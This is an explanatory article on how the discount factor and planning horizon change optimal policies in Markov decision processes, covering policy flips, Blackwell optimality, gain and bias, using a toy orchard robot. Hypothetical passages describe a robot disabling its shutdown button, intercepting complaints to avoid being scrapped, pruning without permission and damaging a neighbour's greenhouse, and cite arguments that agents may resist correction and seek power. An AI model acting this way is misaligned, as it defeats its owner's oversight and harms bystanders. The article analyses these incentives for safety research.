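# How the choice of planning horizon changes the safety of optimal policies

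## What is an agent's planning horizon?

An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it considers outcomes when deciding what to do now. The concept applies to any sequence of decisions, such as a firm's investments or a program's moves in a video game. An agent with a short horizon favours immediate gains, while one with a long horizon will accept a loss now for a larger gain later. The horizon matters for AI safety because the best behaviour over ten steps can differ from the best behaviour over ten thousand. It may affect the risks an AI system takes, the resources it accumulates, and whether it lets people switch it off.

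### A robot in an orchard

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

Suppose a robot picks apples and starts without a cart. At each step it can pick by hand, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves it without a cart, or start building a cart, which earns 0. Finishing the cart takes one more step, which also earns 0. Once the robot has the cart, it earns 2 at every step. The example has three states (no cart, half a cart, cart), and every transition has probability 1. If building sometimes failed, only the transition probabilities would change.

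A policy specifies which action to take in each state. Only the cartless state offers a choice, so there are two policies. One picks by hand forever and earns 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The other builds first and earns 0, 0, 2, 2 and so on. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards from a given starting state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Since the sequence of rewards may never end, this definition also needs a rule for adding it up.

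With a finite horizon, the season ends after some number of steps, T. Suppose every apple counts the same. Hand-picking brings T apples and building brings 2(T − 2). The robot should therefore pick if it has three steps (3 apples against 2), can do either with four, and should build with five or more. The best action depends on the number of steps left as well as on the state. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds.

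If the season never ends and every apple still counts the same, both totals are infinite, so they can't show whether hand-picking or the cart is better. One fix is to compare the long-run average reward per step, called the gain, which is 1 for hand-picking and 2 for the cart. The cart is better by this measure, but the gain doesn't depend on what happens in any finite stretch of time. A robot that sat idle for a million steps before building the cart would also have a gain of 2.

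The usual approach is to keep the infinite future and shrink its weight. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The value of a policy π from a state s is then

V(π, s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …],

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step ahead, and E stands for the expected value. As long as rewards are bounded, the sum is finite. Hand-picking is worth 1/(1 − γ) and building is worth 2γ²/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 that gives 2 against 1, in favour of picking by hand. At γ = 0.9 it gives 10 against 16.2 and at γ = 0.99 it gives 100 against about 196, so the robot should build. The orchard and the rewards have not changed.

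When weights shrink by the same factor at every step, the trade-off between two future dates stays the same as time passes, so the agent never has a reason to drop its own plan. With other weights, the trade-off can change. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, built a small MDP in which an agent could take a reward of 4 at once or wait six steps for 1,000. They tested hyperbolic weights, which fall steeply at first and slowly later. At one setting, the agent never went for the large reward because at every step it planned to take the small one once more first.

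### How far a given discount factor reaches

A discounted agent weights the rewards at successive steps by 1, γ, γ², and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent's choice.

| γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Weight of a reward 10 steps ahead | Share of all weight inside the effective horizon | Steps needed to cover 99% of the weight |
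|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | 75% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 65% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 63% | 459 |

The effective horizon is only a rough cutoff, since for γ near 1 more than a third of the weight lies beyond it. The last column follows from a bound that Dewanto and Gallagher give. If no single reward exceeds r_max, everything from step τ onward is worth at most γ^τ · r_max/(1 − γ), which is a fraction γ^τ of the largest possible total.

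Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the planning horizon by ten and can change behaviour abruptly. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that optimizes only reward with one that also optimizes information gain, on tasks where the agent has to observe before it acts. At γ = 0.9 and 0.95, the information-seeking planner had no advantage on the two tasks that require several observations, because the benefit of observing came too late. At γ = 0.99, its success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a bandit task, where the agent chooses among options with unknown rewards.

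### Discounting as a chance of ending

The discount factor γ can also be read as a probability of survival. Suppose the robot does not discount, but after each step the orchard closes for good with probability 1 − γ. The robot gets the reward t steps ahead only if the orchard stays open t times in a row, which has probability γ^t. The expected total is therefore r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is exactly the discounted sum. So this robot ranks all policies the same way as a discounting robot in an orchard that never closes. The expected number of steps before closure is 1/(1 − γ), so the effective horizon is also the orchard's mean lifetime.

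This reading gives engineers a way to choose γ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process that a controller adjusts once an hour and that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is 175,200 hourly steps, so γ to the power 175,200 must equal 0.7, which makes γ about 0.999998 and the effective horizon about 56 years. The length of the horizon in real time depends on both γ and the length of a step. With hourly steps, γ = 0.99 would give an effective horizon of about four days.

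Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the equivalence holds only if the chance of ending is the same in every state and whatever the agent does. This matters a lot for questions about shutdown. γ can account for random breakdowns, but not for an owner with an off switch that the robot can hide, because the robot's actions then change the chance of ending. The model has to include the switch explicitly, as a state the robot can enter or avoid. The two readings can also differ outside the standard MDP. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) notes that they take different forms in its model of randomised walks on a graph.

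The discount factor γ can represent an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step, about 11% at γ = 0.9, or a real risk of failure, but often it doesn't describe anything in the world. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) observe in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that in some applications it is merely an algorithmic parameter, used to make learning converge or to reduce noise in its estimates. An engineer who chooses 0.99 for such a reason also determines how far ahead the optimal policy plans, perhaps without meaning to. This is one motive for studying Blackwell optimal policies, which stay optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

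### Four things called "horizon"

So far "horizon" has meant how far ahead an agent's preferences reach. AI researchers also use the word for how deeply it searches, how long a training episode lasts, and how long a task an AI system can complete. A system can have a long horizon in one of these senses and a short one in another.

Search depth is the easiest to confuse with preference. With γ = 0.99, building is clearly better for the orchard robot by its own standard. But if the robot adds up only the next four rewards before it acts, picking by hand scores 3.94 and building scores 3.90, so it picks. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never builds. If it adds up five rewards, picking scores 4.90 and building scores 5.82, so it builds. An observer might call the four-step robot impatient, but its preferences are the same as the five-step robot's. *Optimal Farsighted Agents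 Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses "farsighted" to mean a γ close to 1, and assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy for that γ, however much computing it takes.

Where an agent's search ends can affect its plans. In experiments by Lamont and colleagues, a discounting agent searched ten steps ahead. With γ at 0.6 or above, it reliably waited for the reward of 1,000, but some of its recorded plans switched back to the small reward halfway through because a second large reward lay past the tenth step. A planner can reduce this effect by adding an estimate of the value of rewards beyond the point where its search stops. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses such an estimate. In one of its simulated environments, a five-step search clearly outperformed a one-step search, but a nine-step search ended up no better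 than a five-step one.

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" for a quantity other than 1/(1 − γ), one closely related to the number of steps of lookahead a problem requires. Some designers also deliberately plan with a lower γ than the one they use to judge the result. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *POMRL* (2022) both study this for agents that must learn a model of their world from limited data, because errors in the model affect long plans more. In both papers, the best planning γ rises as the model improves. The lower γ in such a system compensates for the model's inaccuracy, and the designers still care about later rewards.

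A training episode is one run of interaction, after which the environment resets. Its length need not match the horizon implied by the discount factor, γ, used in training. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) trained agents on a task of fixed, finite length and found that the standard algorithm failed when γ exceeded 0.99, so getting the highest total reward over the episode meant training with a shorter horizon than the task required. Whether a system trained in short episodes learns goals that stop at the episode's end is a separate question.

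The most widely quoted horizon in AI at present, the 50% time horizon, measures a model's ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model has an even chance of completing. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), frontier models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

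These figures measure difficulty, and METR warns against reading them as the time an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. These figures also don't determine γ. A system could produce a week's worth of code while caring only about the next test result, and a robot with γ = 0.999999 might only be able to pick apples. From here on, "horizon" by itself means how far ahead an agent's preferences reach.

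### Caution, resource acquisition and deference

Three kinds of behaviour matter most for safety. Each is defined by which actions a policy takes in which states, so checking for them doesn't require attributing fear, greed or loyalty to a machine.

A policy is cautious if it chooses a safer action with less reward in the meantime over one that risks severe or irreversible loss. If a path down a steep bank saves the robot a step but wrecks it one time in a hundred, a cautious policy takes the longer way round. A policy acquires resources if it gives up time or reward to reach a state from which it can achieve more later. Building the cart is a harmless example. Turner and colleagues use a broader notion, power, meaning the ability to achieve goals in general. Deference means letting humans correct, advise or shut down the agent. If the orchard's owner has a stop button, a deferential policy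 leaves it working and stops when the owner presses it.

Caution can conflict with deference. For a robot that earns reward only while it runs, shutdown is an irreversible loss, and a policy that disables its shutdown button is cautious about that loss. Any description of a policy as cautious should therefore specify what the policy protects and for whom.

An optimal policy need not be safe. It is optimal because no other policy collects more discounted reward, given the reward function, the transition probabilities and γ. Suppose the robot can shake the trees, which brings one extra apple per step, with or without the cart, but drops branches on the neighbour's greenhouse. If the reward function counts only apples, shaking is optimal for every γ from 0.5 to 0.99, because it earns more reward at every step and doesn't reduce later rewards. Changing the horizon doesn't make the policy avoid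 the damage, because the reward function doesn't include the greenhouse.

The horizon starts to matter once the damage has consequences for the robot. Suppose the neighbour complains, and the owner scraps the robot after ten complaints. A robot with a short horizon may keep shaking, while one with a long horizon has a reason to stop or to intercept the complaints. Which of these is optimal depends on how well each works and how much reward it gives up, as well as on the length of the horizon. Turner and colleagues worry about the second possibility, arguing that even a slightly wrong goal could give an agent an incentive to resist correction and secure resources. They add that learned policies are rarely optimal in realistic tasks, so a theorem about optimal policies shows what a given reward and horizon favour, but a trained system may do something else.

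## Why does the best policy flip as the discount factor changes?

The orchard robot's best policy is to pick by hand at γ = 0.5 and to build a cart at γ = 0.9. Picking by hand is worth 1/(1 − γ) and building a cart is worth 2γ²/(1 − γ). The two values are equal when 2γ² = 1, which puts γ at about 0.707 and the effective horizon at about 3.4 steps. Turner and colleagues call such a change in the set of optimal policies an optimal policy shift.

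In the orchard example, the best policy changes only once as γ rises, from picking by hand to building at γ = 0.707. Other decisions flip more than once, which makes safety testing harder, because an agent that behaves well at a short horizon and at a long one may still behave badly at a horizon in between.

### An agent that asks only at medium horizons

Suppose the robot can prune the owner's oldest trees without permission, or ask first and wait for an answer. Acting without permission shakes down 6 apples at once, while a robot that asks picks only 2 as it waits. If the robot acted without permission, the owner finds out at the next step and locks it in the shed, where it earns 0. If it asked, the owner helps it and it earns 13. At the third step, the trees pruned early bear heavily, so acting earns 12 and asking earns 2. Then the season ends, and the robot earns nothing more either way.

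Only the differences affect the choice. "Act without permission" minus "ask first" gives +4, −13, +10 and then zero forever. With discounting, the advantage of acting is

4 − 13γ + 10γ² = (1 − 2γ)(4 − 5γ),

which is zero at γ = 0.5 and at γ = 0.8.

| γ | Effective horizon, in steps | First difference | Second, discounted | Third, discounted | Advantage of acting | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
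| 0.3 | 1.4 | +4 | −3.9 | +0.9 | +1.0 | act |
| 0.5 | 2 | +4 | −6.5 | +2.5 | 0 | tie |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | +4 | −8.45 | +4.225 | −0.225 | ask |
| 0.8 | 5 | +4 | −10.4 | +6.4 | 0 | tie |
| 0.9 | 10 | +4 | −11.7 | +8.1 | +0.4 | act |
| 0.99 | 100 | +4 | −12.87 | +9.80 | +0.93 | act |

At low γ, the robot acts without permission because the apples available now outweigh the punishment one step later. As γ rises, the punishment gains weight before the later harvest does, because the harvest is two steps away. Asking is the better choice only when γ is between 0.5 and 0.8. Above that range, the robot again acts without permission because the harvest counts enough to make up for the punishment.

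The best choice also switches from acting to asking and back to acting as a finite horizon grows, with no discounting. Acting beats asking by 4 over one step, trails it by 9 over two, and beats it by 1 over three. Acting remains the best choice for any longer horizon.

This robot asks its owner at γ = 0.6 and 0.7 but not at 0.3 or 0.99, so a tester who tried only two of these values could miss the asking entirely or wrongly conclude that the robot defers to its owner at any horizon.

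### Why the number of flips is finite

In a finite MDP, the best policy can't keep flipping forever as γ approaches 1. The reason lies in the form of each policy's value. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the robot that builds a cart, this gives three equations:

V(cart) = 2 + γV(cart), V(half a cart) = γV(cart), V(no cart) = γV(half a cart).

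Their solutions are 2/(1 − γ), 2γ/(1 − γ) and 2γ²/(1 − γ), each a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive the same form for every policy in a finite MDP using Cramer's rule, which expresses each unknown in a set of linear equations as a ratio of two determinants. Both determinants are polynomials in γ because γ appears in the equations only as a multiplier of the transition probabilities. The denominator is never zero when γ is below 1.

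From any given state, the difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials in γ, which is zero only where its numerator is zero. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has at most as many roots as its degree, so the two values are either equal at every γ or equal at finitely many points. With |S| states, the numerator has degree at most 2|S| − 1, so values that aren't equal everywhere can cross at most 2|S| − 1 times.

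The policies that matter here assign one fixed action to each state, and a finite MDP has finitely many of them, so there are finitely many pairs to compare and finitely many crossing points between γ = 0 and γ = 1. Between two neighbouring crossing points no policy overtakes another, so the set of optimal policies stays the same. The last point at which that set changes is the Blackwell threshold, which is 0.8 in the pruning example.

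Smallwood (1966) turned this fact into a practical method in *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*, because people often don't know the right discount factor precisely. He gave a procedure for finding the γ at which two policies tie, then extended it to map the regions in which each policy is best.

Smallwood's procedure covers a chosen range of discount factors that ends below 1, so it can't identify a Blackwell optimal policy. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, extended the map to the whole range from 0 up to 1. Their algorithm starts at γ = 0, where the best policy takes the largest immediate reward in each state. It calculates how far γ can rise before that policy stops being optimal, replaces the action that is no longer optimal, and repeats until one policy remains optimal all the way to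 1.

The test case is a classic problem about a taxi driver who works in three towns. In each town the driver can cruise for passengers or wait at a cab stand. Cruising has the higher expected immediate reward in every town: 8 against 2.75 in town A, 16 against 15 in town B, and 7 against 4 in town C. But waiting at the stand makes the driver much more likely to end up or stay in town B, where the rewards are highest.

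| Discount factor γ | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | cruise | cruise | cruise |
| 0.14 to 0.52 | cruise | stand | cruise |
| 0.52 to 0.79 | cruise | stand | stand |
| 0.79 to 1 | stand | stand | stand |

The driver gives up cruising first in town B, where the switch costs 1, then in town C, where it costs 3, and last in town A, where it costs 5.25. Only four of the eight possible policies are best over some range of γ. The best action in each town changes only once, unlike the robot's decision about pruning.

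The argument depends on the agent maximising an expected sum of rewards. Pitera and Stettner (2026) explain in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* why it fails for an agent that also dislikes variation in its total reward. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so such an agent behaves as if it becomes less averse to risk over time. Its best action in a given state can therefore depend on how much time has passed. There are then infinitely many policies to compare, but the argument requires a finite number.

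### When only one flip is possible

The signs of the reward differences limit how often two policies can swap rank as the discount factor changes. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive roots of a polynomial equals the number of sign changes in its coefficients, ignoring zeros, or is smaller by an even number. The sequence +4, −13, +10 changes sign twice, so it allows two crossings or none. A sequence that changes sign once gives exactly one positive root, but that root may be above 1, outside the range of discount factors.

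When the difference between two policies' rewards changes sign only once over time, a direct proof shows that the preference between them flips at most once as γ rises, even if the rewards never end. Suppose one policy earns more at every step up to step k and less at every step after it. Dividing the discounted difference by γ^k doesn't change its sign. After this division, raising γ gives the early leads less weight and the later deficits more, so the total can only fall and crosses zero at most once. Any plain choice between less now and more later can therefore flip only towards the later reward. In the orchard, for example, hand-picking earns 1 more per step for two steps and 1 less per step ever after.

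Two changes of sign make a double flip possible but don't guarantee one. In the pruning example, a modest change in the punishment can remove the double flip and determine whether a far-sighted robot asks or acts. If the difference at the second step is −12 instead of −13, the polynomial has no real roots and acting is best at every γ. If it is −14, the roots are 0.4 and 1, and asking is best at every γ above 0.4. At about −12.65, the two policies tie at a single γ and asking is never better.

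In a related result from economics, *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (Quah and Strulovici, 2013) proves that a more patient agent sticks with a project for longer if it is free to stop at any time and the payoff from stopping is never negative. This holds even when the payoffs are random and the agent learns about them over time. It follows that more patient agents search longer for a job or a house. They also experiment longer with an uncertain option before settling for a safe one, as long as the uncertain options are unrelated to each other.

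The best policy flips twice because acting without permission commits the pruning robot to the punishment as well as to both gains. If the robot could act and then go back to earning what an obedient robot earns whenever it liked, the best policy would never flip. At every γ, the robot would take the 4 extra apples and stop there, because the rest of the sequence is worth −13 + 10γ one step later, which is always negative.

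When an agent can stop only at certain times, the effect of patience can reverse, so that a more patient agent stops earlier. Suppose an agent must either quit at once or stay for exactly two steps, earning 4 and then losing 13. Staying is worth 4 − 13γ, so the agent stays if γ is below about 0.31 and quits if it is higher.

The condition on the stopping payoff matters too. Suppose stopping means doing a chore, with a payoff of −1 today or −2 tomorrow. An agent with γ = 0.4 puts it off, because the discounted payoff of waiting is −0.8. With γ = 0.6 that payoff is −1.2, so the agent does the chore today. Quah and Strulovici mention an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a more patient agent may stop polluting earlier.

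Their last caveat concerns agents that can influence the project as well as stop it. They describe a state that rises from 0 at a speed of 1 or 2, chosen by the agent. Between 1 and 10 the agent earns a large reward per unit of time, and above 10 it would lose as much, so every agent stops at 10. Below 1, going slowly earns a small reward and going fast brings a small loss. A sufficiently patient agent hurries through this range to reach the large reward sooner, while an impatient one goes slowly. Both then go slowly from 1 to 10. The patient agent stops after 9.5 units of time if it hurries all the way to 1, while an agent that never hurries stops after 10 units.

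Quah and Strulovici show that a weaker result holds when the future depends only on the current state and the stopping payoff is never negative. If continuing is worthwhile for an agent in some state, it is also worthwhile for a more patient agent in that state. But the more patient agent may take actions that bring it to a stopping point sooner.

### What an environment needs for a flip

Whether γ can change the best policy depends partly on which states lead to which. Turner and colleagues study deterministic MDPs, in which each action has only one possible result, with rewards that depend only on the state. They find that the best choice in a starting state can change with γ, for at least one reward function, only if it is possible to delay gratification.

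To state the condition exactly, take two states that the agent can enter next and call them Quick and Slow. Slow must lead in one step to a third state, Prize, that Quick doesn't lead to in one step. In addition, at least one of the following must hold:

- The agent can't go straight from the starting state to Prize.
- Quick leads in one step neither back to itself nor to Slow.

The orchard example meets the first of these conditions. Quick is staying without a cart, Slow is having half a cart, and Prize is having the finished cart. If Quick gives a small reward and Prize a large one, a short-sighted agent takes the small reward, while a far-sighted agent goes through Slow to reach Prize.

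In the other case, the agent can reach Prize immediately but does better by visiting Slow first. The proof uses rewards of 1 for Quick, 0.99 for Slow and 0.9 for Prize. An agent that counts only the next state chooses Quick. Suppose the agent can collect Quick's reward at most every second step and gets no other reward on that route. Counting from the next step, Quick is worth at most 1/(1 − γ²), which is 1.33 at γ = 0.5. Going to Slow and then Prize is worth at least 0.99 + 0.9γ, which is 1.44, so the agent no longer chooses Quick.

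The best policy cannot flip if the agent can move from any state to any other in one step and can also stay put, because it then goes straight to the state with the highest reward and stays there, whatever its γ. Few realistic environments are like this, so in most of them at least one reward function produces a flip. The reward function a designer has chosen may not.

*Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) gives a test that takes the actual rewards into account and allows random transitions. If the optimal value is the same in every state at even one γ, the set of optimal policies is the same for every γ. In that case the best immediate reward is the same in every state, so an agent gains nothing by giving up reward now to reach a different state.

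Turner and colleagues also bound how many times the preference between two policies can flip as γ changes. They represent each policy by its visitation distribution, which records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. In a deterministic MDP with finitely many states, a fixed policy passes through some states once and then enters a loop. If the loop has k states, the policy's value is a polynomial in γ divided by 1 − γ^k. The difference between two such values is a fraction whose numerator has degree at most 2|S| − 1, and the preference can switch only where that numerator is zero. One root is at γ = 0, because both policies start in the same state and collect the same first reward, so at most 2|S| − 2 switches remain.

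If rewards belong to states, the pruning example needs eight states: a start, three along each route, and an end. The bound is then 14 switches, and the example has two. Turner and colleagues conjectured that the true limit for a pair is |S| − 1, and that the total number of shifts for a reward function grows no faster than the square of the number of states.

### The policy jumps but the value doesn't

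As γ passes 0.8, the pruning robot's best policy switches from asking to acting, but its optimal value barely changes, going from 13.52 at γ = 0.79 to 13.87 at γ = 0.81. The optimal value is the higher of the two policies' values, and it doesn't jump at the switch because both policies are worth exactly the same, 13.68, at γ = 0.8.

Feinberg and He show that the optimal value is continuous in γ for every finite MDP, and they limit how fast it can change. Between discount factors α and β, with β the larger, the optimal value of any state changes by at most

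(β − α)/(1 − β) × M,

where M is the largest absolute optimal value of any state, measured at whichever of the two discount factors makes it smaller. In the pruning example M is 14.58, the value at γ = 0.79 of the state after asking. Going from 0.79 to 0.81 can therefore change no state's value by more than about 1.53. The starting state's value actually changes by 0.36. No similar bound exists for actions, since the robot either asks or doesn't.

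A plot of the robot's optimal value against γ therefore shows no jump at 0.8, but anything the reward function omits can still change abruptly there, including whether the robot asks the owner for permission. The two policies also have nearly equal value near the threshold. At γ = 0.79, acting without permission lowers the robot's value by only 0.03 out of 13.52, or about 0.2%. A learning algorithm whose value estimates are off by 1% could settle on either policy, even though asking is strictly optimal.

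## What do average, bias and Blackwell optimality each require?

For every γ above 0.8 and below 1, the pruning robot's best policy is to act without permission, which makes that policy Blackwell optimal. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a Blackwell optimal policy.

Two other criteria don't use a discount factor. Average optimality, also called gain optimality, requires the highest long-run average reward per step. Bias optimality also requires the highest bias among the policies that achieve that average. A policy's bias is the total reward it collects above or below its own long-run average. A policy must meet each criterion from every starting state. Every Blackwell optimal policy is bias optimal, and every bias optimal policy is average optimal, but neither statement is true in reverse.

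### Splitting a policy's value into gain and bias

Write g for a policy's gain from a given starting state and h for its bias. The gain is the limit of the average expected reward over N steps as N grows. The bias adds up how far each reward lies from the gain:

h = E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + …].

The orchard robot that builds a cart earns 0 in each of the first two steps and 2 in every step after that. Its gain is 2 and its bias is −2 − 2 = −4. Hand-picking has a gain of 1 and a bias of 0. Each bias is measured from its own policy's average, so comparing biases makes sense only between policies with the same gain. Hand-picking's higher bias therefore doesn't make it better.

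If rewards cycle, the sum of their deviations from the gain may never converge. For example, a policy that earns 2, 0, 2, 0, ... has a gain of 1, and the running total of its deviations alternates between 1 and 0. In such cases, *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes* (Cao and Zhang, 2005) uses the long-run average of the running total, which gives a bias of 1/2 here.

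Gain and bias together describe discounted value near γ = 1. Each reward r_t equals g + (r_t − g), so the discounted sum splits into two parts:

V = (g + γg + γ²g + …) + E[(r₀ − g) + γ(r₁ − g) + γ²(r₂ − g) + …].

The first part is g/(1 − γ). The second is the bias with its later terms shrunk by discounting. As γ approaches 1 the shrinkage disappears, and in a finite MDP this part approaches h. Therefore

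V = g/(1 − γ) + h + e(γ),

where the error e(γ) goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this form to Blackwell's 1962 paper.

For the robot that builds a cart, the value 2γ²/(1 − γ) equals 2/(1 − γ) − 4 + 2(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the three terms are 20, −4 and 0.2, which add up to 16.2. At γ = 0.99 they are 200, −4 and 0.02. As γ approaches 1, the gain term grows without limit, the bias stays at −4 and the last term approaches zero.

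*When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) proves that the discounted value V never differs from g/(1 − γ) by more than the span of the bias, which is the difference between the highest and lowest bias across states. The cart-building policy has a bias of −4 with no cart, −2 with half a cart and 0 with a cart. The span is 4, so g/(1 − γ) is within 4 of the policy's discounted value at any γ.

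### Breaking ties one order at a time

The error e(γ) is itself a series in powers of 1 − γ. The full expansion has a coefficient for 1/(1 − γ), which is the gain, a constant, which is the bias, and then coefficients for 1 − γ, (1 − γ)² and so on. In 1969 the operations researcher Arthur Veinott turned this into a hierarchy of criteria, numbered d = −1, 0, 1, 2 and up. A policy π* is d-sensitive optimal if, for every rival π and every starting state, the limit of

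(V(π*) − V(π)) / (1 − γ)^d

as γ approaches 1 is at least zero. At d = −1, the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in gain. At d = 0, it leaves the difference alone. That difference goes to plus or minus infinity if the gains differ, and to the difference in bias if they tie. At d = 1, it divides by 1 − γ, which brings up the next coefficient if gain and bias both tie.

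Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, describe this as comparing the coefficients in lexicographic order, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter, then second. When γ is close enough to 1, the first coefficient that differs determines which of two policies is worth more, and if none differs, the two are worth the same. A policy that satisfies the optimality criterion of every order is Blackwell optimal.

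| Difference between two policies' rewards | Difference in value, with x = 1 − γ | Order that breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1, +1, +1, … | 1/x − 4 + 2x | d = −1 (gain) |
| +4, −13, +10, 0, 0, … | 1 − 7x + 10x² | d = 0 (bias) |
| +1, −1, 0, 0, … | x | d = 1 |
| +1, −2, +1, 0, … | x² | d = 2 |

The first row compares building a cart with picking by hand. The second is the pruning example, in which both routes end with no further reward, so both have a gain of 0. The bias favours acting without permission because its rewards add up to 1 more than those for asking. The term −7x makes asking the better choice when γ is between 0.5 and 0.8. Above 0.8, x is small enough that the bias determines the better choice.

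In the third row, one policy might earn 2 and then 0 while the other earns 1 and then 1. Both totals are 2, so gain and bias tie, but the first policy gets its reward sooner and is better at every γ below 1. Cao and Zhang explain why the policies differ at the next order. The bias gives every step's deviation the same weight, while the coefficient after it uses weights of −1, −2, −3 and so on, which penalise later reward. The first policy's rewards differ from the second's by +1 and then −1, so its coefficient is higher by −1 + 2 = 1.

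Veinott's analysis implies that in a finite MDP with n states, any policy that is optimal at order n − 2 is also Blackwell optimal, so higher orders add no further requirement. Dewanto and Gallagher give a textbook example with three states in which two policies tie on gain and bias and differ only at d = 1, which shows that optimality at order n − 2 can be necessary. A lower order may be enough in larger models. Gaubert and colleagues show that an order proportional to √(n log W) is enough if transitions are deterministic and rewards are whole numbers no larger than W.

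The order after bias is useful in training language models. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts the reward for a correct answer by the number of tokens (word fragments) the model uses to reason. Rewards stop once the model has answered, so every policy has a gain of 0. The bias is the probability of a correct answer, and the next order favours shorter successful reasoning. Blackwell optimality therefore puts accuracy first and uses reasoning length only to choose between equally accurate policies.

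This ordering depends on γ being close enough to 1. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time after 1,000 tokens and another is right 85% of the time after 2,000. At γ = 0.9999 their discounted values are 0.72 and 0.70, so the less accurate policy ranks higher. At γ = 0.99999 the values are 0.79 and 0.83, so the more accurate policy ranks higher.

### Why a Blackwell optimal policy exists

Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the existence proof, whose first step is that the number of crossing points is finite. The second step takes any γ between the last crossing point and 1, and a policy that is optimal for it. A rival could overtake this policy at some higher γ only if the difference between their values passed through zero, but no crossings remain. The policy is therefore optimal from that γ all the way up to 1.

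Blackwell's 1962 paper studies the case without discounting, which Ronald Howard had treated in a 1960 book. In the abstract, reprinted by Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell calls this case "substantially more difficult" and approaches it as a limit of discounted problems. He describes his results as slightly beyond Howard's but incomplete. *An axiomatic basis for Blackwell optimality* (Jonsson, 2017) derives the criterion from axioms, again for finitely many states and actions.

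The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* cites an example by Lehrer and Sorin with countably many states, finitely many actions and deterministic transitions. As γ approaches 1, the optimal discounted value, suitably scaled, approaches a different limit from the one the best n-step average approaches as n grows, and the best long-run average differs from both. In this model, no policy stays even nearly optimal for all discount factors close to 1.

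### Losses that average reward ignores

Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, call the gain "underselective" because many policies can have the highest gain. In their simplest example, an agent chooses once between a reward of 100 and a reward of 1, then earns 1 per step forever. Both choices have a gain of 1, so average optimality allows either. Their biases are 99 and 0, so bias optimality requires choosing the 100. Lewis and Puterman also describe a warehouse manager who could follow any ordering policy for a finite time, switch to an optimal one, and still achieve the best long-run average cost.

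An average-optimal policy can also begin by doing harm. Suppose the orchard robot already has its cart and could earn 2 at every step. It instead wrecks the irrigation system for a million steps, at a reward of −1,000 per step, and then picks apples for 2 per step forever. Compared with picking apples from the start, it loses 1,002 per step while wrecking, or about a billion in total. Its average reward is about 1 after a billion steps, about 1.999 after a trillion, and exactly 2 in the limit, so its policy is average-optimal. A policy with one fixed action per state can behave this way if the wrecking takes the robot through a million different states.

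Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, goes further and argues that the order of rewards has no effect on the gain. This is true when finitely many rewards are rearranged, but not always when infinitely many are. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on has a gain of 1/2, but spreading out the same ones and zeros as 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on lowers the gain to 1/3. A delay can therefore change the gain if it keeps growing, but not if it ends.

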